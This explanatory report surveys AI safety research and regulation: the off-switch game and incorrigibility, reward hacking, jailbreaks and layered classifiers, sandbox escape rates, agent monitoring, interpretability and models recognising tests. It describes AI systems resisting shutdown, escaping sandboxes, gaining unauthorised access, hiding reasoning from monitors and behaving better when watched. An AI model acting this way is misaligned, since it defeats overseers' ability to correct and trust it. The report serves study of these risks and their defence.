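| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, because revenue and engagement start out neglected and moving resources towards them is worthwhile. But after the best point, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, until everyone is worse off than at the start. Someone who looked only at the score, or checked the results early, would see nothing wrong.

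In this table the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can end up worse off by any amount if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features the objective mentions and however the machine maximises it. They assume that the trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, for example because each extra unit of revenue matters less than the one before. They also assume that the machine keeps optimising without limit and that nobody intervenes.

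Those last two conditions are the easiest to question. Companies retrain their models, and people switch systems off. The machine in the proof also has no connection to human values except its objective, whereas a language model learns a good deal about those values from text. The theorem is better read as an account of what very strong optimisation does to things people forgot to include in the objective than as a forecast for a particular product.

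Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave every feature that the objective doesn't mention as it found it. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, but it is hard to tell a machine to protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is to let people replace the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the objective always names what people currently care about most, if the machine takes only what it needs from the unmentioned features, and if it does not change the world faster than people can respond. Without the second condition, the safest policy is to switch the machine off immediately. The last condition is Wiener's point about speed, and it gives a technical reason for pacing, because an imperfect objective is much less dangerous while people still have time to correct it.

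### A machine that is unsure of its goal

People can correct a machine's objective only if the machine doesn't prevent it. A machine that is certain of its goal may have a reason to resist, since it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a mathematical model to propose building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat a person's decision to switch them off as information about it.

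The game has one human and one robot. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −50. A human who judges correctly will allow the action if it is worth +10 and stop it if it is worth −50, but one who errs with probability *e* will sometimes do the opposite.

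| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Acts at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Defers to a human who never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Defers to a human who errs with probability *e* | 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 50 × *e* | 9 − 14*e* |

If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 5 more than acting, which is the expected loss that the human's veto prevents (10% of 50). Nobody has to program the robot to obey, because by its own calculation it does better if it leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot strictly prefers to defer whenever the human always judges correctly and the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

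Human error weakens the case for deferring. Deferring beats acting only while 9 − 14*e* is more than 4, so the human's error rate, *e*, must be below about 36%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can work out well enough what it should do, the toddler is a terrible judge of driving, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

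A fixed error rate is a simplification, because people in the original game make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so they would rarely approve an action worth −50. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any set of beliefs the robot might have, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. In this general version, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

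For advanced AI, the worry is that *e* may rise with the system's abilities. Few people can judge thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, or a research plan in a field they do not know. Training can make this worse, as in the experiment where human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators but no better at being right. A company that relies on human approval should therefore measure how often its reviewers catch planted mistakes, and do so again for each new model.

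But an assistant that is too uncertain about what its user wants will propose useless things or ask so many questions that it saves no time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also concede that in their game the robot learns only from the human's decision. If it could learn about the human's wishes another way, it might do better by disabling its off switch, finding out more and then deciding for itself.

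### When the machine is sure of the wrong thing

The argument so far assumes that the robot's uncertainty is accurate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people most need an off switch when something in the robot is already broken, and that the broken part may be the part that makes the robot defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goal from what the person does.

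Suppose, in the earlier example, that the designers get the robot's starting beliefs (its "prior") wrong, so that it puts the chance of the bad outcome at 1% when it is really 10%. By the robot's calculation, acting at once is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.4*e*, so it will defer only to someone who errs less than about 5% of the time. With a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, the robot acts without asking, and the true expected value is 4, whereas deferring would have given 7.6. If the robot rules out the bad outcome altogether, it calculates no gain from deferring, even to a perfect reviewer.

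In Carey's own example, a machine has a 10% chance of a programming error that puts a plus sign in its reward where there should be a minus, and otherwise works properly. In half of the cases with the error, the machine calculates a gain of 54 when the real result is a loss of 50. This happens 5% of the time, which makes an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, more than the machine can gain from all the other cases combined. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying it would mean giving up a large gain.

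Carey then tries some repairs. If engineers hard-wire the machine to stop on command, the human can again benefit, with an expected value of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, it will, and the human loses again. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes it do so even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works in some versions of the game and fails in others, depending on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises its reward. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified component, because designers are unlikely to get all of a machine's beliefs right.

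More observation does not necessarily help either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there can be a limit to what a machine learns from watching someone act. Suppose a person who wants tea always fills the kettle first, while a person who wants coffee is equally likely to fill the kettle or grind the beans first. A machine that starts with even odds and sees the person fill the kettle can raise its estimate for tea only to two-thirds, even if the person never makes a mistake. A person who knew the machine was watching could settle the question with a word or a deliberate hint, so systems that infer intent probably need people who actively try to teach them.

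Training determines what a current language model does when it is unsure, since no developer writes a table of probabilities about human wishes into it. The off-switch game does not guarantee that training will produce the right kind of doubt.

### Learning a different goal from the one stated

A system can also go wrong when its designers have stated the goal correctly. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) sets out the usual terms. "Outer alignment" problems arise when the stated objective differs from what people want, as with the boat. "Inner alignment" problems arise when the objective is correct but the system's behaviour departs from it.

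Goal misgeneralization is an inner alignment problem that arises because more than one goal may produce the same high-scoring behaviour in training. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

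The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in training, running to the right earned exactly the same score as getting the coin, so training could not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the mistake less common, because the two goals no longer always earned the same score. This remedy works only if designers anticipate the ambiguity. For an AI agent at work, a harder ambiguity is between doing what users want and doing what looks good to whoever is checking. Both earn the same score when the checker notices everything, but doing what looks good earns more when the checker misses something.

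*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, reported that reward hacking learned in training can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Rewording the training prompt to openly permit the hack, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this spread. The idea is that a model that cheats against instructions may learn a general habit of breaking rules, which is less likely if the cheating is allowed.

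So a sentence in a prompt can change what a system learns from an unchanged reward. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to manage the risk by stating the task carefully, because a sentence is easy to add. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind triggers in the context, so a model may seem fixed until something in a prompt sets off the old behaviour.

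### Written rules and how well models follow them

Developers now do much of their problem formulation in ordinary prose. Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution", a set of principles about how they should behave. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranges from firm limits, such as not producing extremist content, to matters of character, such as showing empathy. Such documents can cover far more of what people care about than a points score can, which partly addresses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worry about omissions.

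Developers' written rules for their models help only if the models follow them. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe *SpecEval* as the first systematic audit of whether they do. The researchers split each company's document into statements and had a language model write test prompts for each one, keeping 20 per statement. The model under test answered the prompts, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. For the main result, the judge came from the same company as the model under test, because a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge.

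| Document | Statements | Test prompts | Answers judged to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google's rules for Sparrow, an early research chatbot | 23 | 460 | 64% |

Ordinary requests would probably produce lower violation rates than these, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to draw out a range of good and bad answers. The Google figure comes from testing later models against rules written for a different system. The audit covered models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the companies have long since replaced. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also revised their documents.

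An average over a whole document also hides how often the model follows each rule, which is what a board or regulator most needs to know. Complying four times out of five would be tolerable for a rule about the tone of an apology but alarming for a rule about weapons. GPT-4.1, for example, did well on OpenAI's rule that refusals should be short and free of preaching, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. A useful report to a regulator would give results for each rule, with far more tests for the rules that guard against catastrophe.

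Ahmed and colleagues also cite an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals in training. The specification was right, but training rewarded behavior that violated it.

Sometimes the rule itself is faulty. Under one statement in the version of the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the model had to try to prevent imminent harm but also disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. The researchers read the judges' explanations and found that the models had lost marks for being too helpful, in one case for explaining how to perform CPR. Developers increasingly use written statements like this one to produce the reward in training, so a badly worded statement can become a faulty reward function. A model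 that learned to score well on this one would have learned to withhold instructions that might save someone's life.

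## Building safeguards and testing them

Models can break written rules, so developers add safeguards in layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The earliest layers shape the model through training, while later ones operate outside it and may still work if the training went wrong.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can begin by removing dangerous material from the training data, such as detailed writing on how to make a pathogen or attack a computer network. Users can't extract information from a model that never learned it. This mainly protects against misuse, although an agent that is bad at hacking is also less likely to break out of a test environment.

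Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from both the later training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept the general programming material.

The obvious test is to train a similar model without the filtering and compare the two. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The previous model had scored 33%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of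 the gain from one model to the next. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better on specialised knowledge with few harmless uses.

Moonshot had a particular reason to filter the data, because K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users can then remove its refusals and filters, and Moonshot cannot monitor them, fix faults in their copies or take the model back. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, warns that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a filter, but someone who has the weights and the missing material can retrain the model on it.

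### Teaching a model to refuse

After pre-training, developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones. To test the model, they send it dangerous requests in many wordings and count how often it helps. They also need to try harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would pass the first test.

Refusal training stops people who simply ask for harmful information, but it fails against jailbreaks, which are requests presented in ways that get around it. The knowledge is still in the model's weights, and the training has only made the model unlikely to offer it in situations like those the training covered.

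Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, though. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of very hard science questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An amateur who needs a long series of correct instructions would struggle at either level of accuracy. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can look for ones that do less damage to the answers.

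Refusals can also get worse from one model to the next. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on its November 2026 models, Mowshowitz noticed that some harmlessness scores had slipped, though most were still very high. Developers have to repeat these tests for every release.

### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A filter, or classifier, is a separate model that checks the conversation and blocks dangerous exchanges. Even if a user gets the main model to produce a dangerous answer, the filter can still block it. Anthropic's first study of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), started with written rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model used the rules to generate many examples, and the researchers trained one filter on them for users' messages and another for the main model's answers. When a new threat appears,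 developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

Each of those filters checked only half of the conversation, and attackers found ways to make each half look harmless alone. So Cunningham and colleagues built a filter that checks the answer together with the request. They also tried a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small filter screens everything and passes the roughly one-tenth it finds suspicious to a better filter.

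To test the filters, they paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it alone got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filters | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
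|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The apparent halving of the risk in the second row is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four on average, and would produce two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. The third row makes an improvement more believable.

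The final version resisted attacks even better. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that got all eight answers in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. When Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

Paid volunteers are not the best attackers, however. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A regulator who reads that no tester broke a filter should ask who the testers were and how long they had.

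Filters can also block too much. Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, fired on about 5% of ordinary queries. That is a hundred times the rate in Anthropic's study, though these filters covered more subjects, including hacking and AI development. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than the version before it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, but the number of blocks alone doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through.

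### Limiting access and sealing off tests

Some AI abilities help defenders but are dangerous if misused, so Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, and when it blocks a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations generally have to pass a verification programme to use it. If nobody could use Mythos, defenders could miss some bugs. According to Help Net Security, one security firm found that one in six of the bugs Mythos confirmed had been missed by every other leading model it tried.

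A verified customer may still lose a password or employ someone dishonest. Another weakness is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The copy can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale, and reports that its countermeasures cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers in this way to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. If that is right, limits on access to Fable did not keep its abilities out of an open-weight model.

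Developers also have to contain models before release, because tests of dangerous abilities often run with other safeguards switched off. They use a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching real systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox before they broke into Hugging Face.

It is useful to test both whether a sandbox can contain a model and whether the model tries to get out. Anthropic tested how models behaved in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox, and Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it.

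| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% within one family of models is impressive. The difference between the last two rows is only about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. At 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 still crossed the line more than 50 times, although agents doing ordinary work rarely get a task they can only finish by escaping.

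Containment can fail because of ordinary mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames poor operational security, but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better containment would have prevented the unauthorised access, but it would not have fixed either fault.

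### Monitoring agents at work

Developers can monitor how an agent uses its tools. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block a step or alert a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that good monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Monitoring is one of the few safeguards that can catch a fault the developers did not know about when they released the model.

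Testers measure a monitor by giving it records of known violations and counting how many it misses. In one British simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 51% when the testers also gave it the earlier model's full written reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

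Surprisingly, the monitor performed worse when it could also read the agent's reasoning. The reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse that misled the monitor, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain the result or state how many records the comparison used. Other studies have found cases where reading the reasoning helped. A company should test its monitor with and without the reasoning before deciding whether to include it.

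A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment that Exame describes, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models may be harder to follow because they need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

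*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for UK AISI, tracks the properties that make monitoring possible. It finds that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Outside testers have also found gaps in a leading company's monitoring of its own agents.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers may have to examine the model's internal workings instead. As a model runs, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean.

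Early progress did not last. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that in 2023 researchers found combinations of artificial neurons that seemed to match particular concepts. By 2025, teams that had mapped the same model had got different results. A combination that researchers had labelled "God" might become active on any vaguely religious text, or on text unrelated to religion.

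Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer way to translate activations into English. One copy of the model receives activations and writes a description of them. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activations.

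To test the method, Anthropic deliberately misaligned a model, training it to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor then had to find the motive without seeing the data that instilled it. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% with other tools. That is a big improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

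The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. Anyone can check those details against the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to spot. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates a long passage for every activation it translates. Anthropic looks for themes across many descriptions and tries to confirm them in other ways.

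In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but the team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

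Another way of reading a model's internals takes less computation and is already used against misuse. The final filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested begins with a "probe", a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score for how dangerous an exchange looks. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. But developers train a probe to detect specific things, whereas a text description of the activations might reveal something they had not thought of.

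### Proving that software is correct

Mathematical proof can rule out a fault completely if someone can define the fault precisely. In formal verification, a person writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. A proof then shows that the program meets the specification on every input it covers, including inputs no tester would have tried.

A small program called a proof checker checks every step of a proof. Lean, a widely used proof language, has several versions of its checker, written in different programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

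The seL4 project proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls everything else on a computer. The proofs rule out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it and may let an attacker in. But writing the proofs took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

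AI is making formal software verification much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs. One result guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. This guarantee is strong, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error.

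Proofs also rest on assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined one announcement of a verified system, SP1, and listed the assumptions behind its proofs. Some were usual, such as that the proof checker is correct, but the list also included that the system's memory is consistent and that certain lookup tables are accurate. Someone told only that the system was "verified" would probably not guess that its proofs depended on these assumptions.

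The specification may be incomplete too. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once real people use a program. Specifications are even harder to write for advanced AI, because nobody knows how to define "does not help anyone build a weapon" precisely enough for a proof. Developers can currently prove things about the software around a model, such as a sandbox, but not that the model will behave well. Even a perfectly verified sandbox gives no protection if somebody configures it to allow internet access.

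### How much several layers add up to

If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous attempts and fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If there is also a 2% chance of a single flaw that defeats all three layers at once, the total rises to about 2.1% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), which is 21 times as high.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
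| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.1% |
| A fourth layer that has the same flaw | 2.0% |
| A fourth layer that does not have it | 0.2% |

Adding more layers of the same kind barely reduces the risk here, while adding a different kind of layer removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. If the 2% is the chance that the flaw exists at all, the average combines a 98% chance that the safeguards work very well with a 2% chance that anyone who discovers the flaw can use it every time.

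If a company builds its agent, filter and monitor from the same family of models, a trick that fools one may fool the others. Exame reports that UK AISI has raised this concern about monitors. People can also disable several safeguards at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the tests that led to their 2026 incidents.

Developers can measure how much their layers overlap in the attacks they miss by trying the same attacks on each layer separately and recording which ones succeed. If two filters each miss the same 10% of attacks, together they still miss 10%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with an ordinary filter partly because the two appeared to catch different things.

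### The limits of a clean record

A system can pass thousands of tests and still fail many times in wide use. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which would still allow about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

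When a series of trials produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of trials. To lower that limit to one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot establish that.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are representative of real use. For misuse they usually aren't, because attackers don't choose requests at random. They keep looking until something works, and then they can reuse it. The time they need to find a jailbreak is a more useful measure. In the work by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four jailbreaks that got all the target questions answered despite the older pair of filters, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the filter that read both sides of the conversation, and it took 100 hours.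 A company can compare those figures with the effort a determined group would make, which might be far more than 100 hours.

### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of testing a model's own inclinations is that the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic used its translation tool to look for suspicion that Claude did not put into words. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the tool found signs of suspicion 16% of the time. It found them on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, but less than 1% of the time in real conversations.

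The tool makes mistakes, but mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce such a difference between tests and real use. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the measure exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the models' written reasoning seldom mentioned a test.

OpenAI found a similar contrast in what models did write. In one test, six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, its coding agent. The Codex figures matter too, because a model that mistakes real work for a test might also treat real damage as simulated.

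There is evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The Decoder describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, edited models' written reasoning. The models secretly broke the rules more often when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, and less often when they added such remarks. Some of the good behaviour seen in ordinary tests may therefore disappear in use.

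How much this weakens a clean record depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a random 26% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those, the other 2,220 still count, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.14%. But if it recognises exactly the tests that offer a tempting chance to misbehave, 3,000 clean trials might provide almost no evidence, because only those tests could have exposed the problem.

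Mythos 5.2 had the lowest rate of sandbox escapes, but it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testers and interpretability. Developers could make the tests more informative by building them from records of real work, and by reporting results separately for trials in which neither the model's written reasoning nor its internal activity suggested suspicion.

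### Making a safety case for a catastrophe

A safety case brings this evidence together. It begins with a claim, such as "this agent is safe to use for writing our software", breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and explains why the evidence is enough. A good case also sets out the best reasons to think the argument is wrong and how much doubt remains after they are answered.

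Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The danger is that the agent secretly pursues its own goals. The company might argue that it would notice this and shut the agent down. That argument raises difficult questions about how long detection and shutdown would take, whether the agent's abilities might grow in the meantime, and what to do about code already running in robots the company has sold.

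A safety case has to use simplifications, such as assuming that future tasks will resemble past ones. Barrett and colleagues want developers to list these simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision being made. They also worry that companies in a hurry, helped by AI writing tools, will produce coherent documents that nobody understands. They would therefore require the person who signs the decision to show that they can explain the case, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone. Companies that buy AI systems face a further obstacle, because developers do not currently provide safety cases for the underlying models that customers could use as a basis for their own.

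Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk has some of the features of a safety case. According to Mowshowitz, it consists of numbered claims, and for each new model the company reports which have changed. For Mythos 5.2, greater abilities weakened several claims, but Anthropic judged that the remaining support was more than enough. Mowshowitz agreed for now, but feared that a series of small changes, each easy to dismiss, could eventually leave the argument no longer credible. Anthropic has changed its rating of the risk before, raising it from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

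Catastrophic risks demand much more reliable safeguards. Barrett and colleagues point out that moving from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes far more rigour and evidence. Aviation reached that level partly by investigating crashes and changing the aircraft. Nobody can learn that way from a failure that destroys a society, so the safety case has to be right the first time.

Test results alone are not enough to make such a case. Suppose 3,000 trials without a dangerous attempt show that such attempts occur in at most 0.1% of tasks, and that a monitor misses 19% of them, as in the British simulation. There could still be up to 190 undetected attempts in every million tasks, or 510 if the monitor misses 51%. Most would presumably cause no harm, but the tests do not measure how many.

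The developer therefore has to explain what would prevent a catastrophe, as well as report how often failures occur. The most convincing argument is that the system is not capable of causing one, even when skilled testers do their best to bring the ability out. That argument gets harder to make as models improve. Once it no longer holds, the developer has to show that the system lacks the necessary access, or that several safeguards with no common weakness would all have to fail. The developer also needs evidence that the model did not behave well only because it recognised the tests, and that staff can detect and stop an escape faster than it can spread.

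Developers can learn some of what they need to know from smaller failures, without waiting for a catastrophe. They can count attempted escapes, stolen credentials and missed alarms, and say in advance how many would make them stop. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not do this clearly enough for biology and hacking, where it is hard to tell which results would have changed the company's verdict. Tests are not really evidence for a verdict that no result could have changed.

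Sometimes a developer will be unable to show that a model is safe to release. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their most capable unreleased models can ever be safe to release, and whether to train stronger ones before safety methods improve. A safety case that makes this problem clear before release is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it.

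## Restricting developers and checking that they comply

The developer, a regulator or several governments together may have the power to act on a worrying safety case. Whoever writes a restriction has to decide when it applies, what the developer must do, how to check that the developer complies, and what happens if it doesn't. The table lists kinds of restriction, roughly from mildest to strictest.

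| Restriction | Status | Trigger | Duty | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own commitment | Voluntary | A capability level the company chose | Add safeguards before going further | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days | Company reports and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
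| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | The same | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
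| Power to block a model | Amodei's proposal | An unacceptable risk to the public | Do not train, use or release it | Agencies or licensed testers | For Congress to set |
| Waiting period | Amodei's proposal | A model much more capable than earlier ones | Wait 60–90 days before using it to improve future models | Embedded evaluators | For Congress to set |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Bill, in committee | Training above 10^25 operations | Pause until a federal review process is running; build no superintelligence | Federal review | Up to 20 years in prison |
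| Treaty to halt development | Researchers' proposal | Training above 10^24 operations | Do not train | Chip tracking and inspections | Sanctions or, in the extreme, forcible disruption |

### What companies have promised and done

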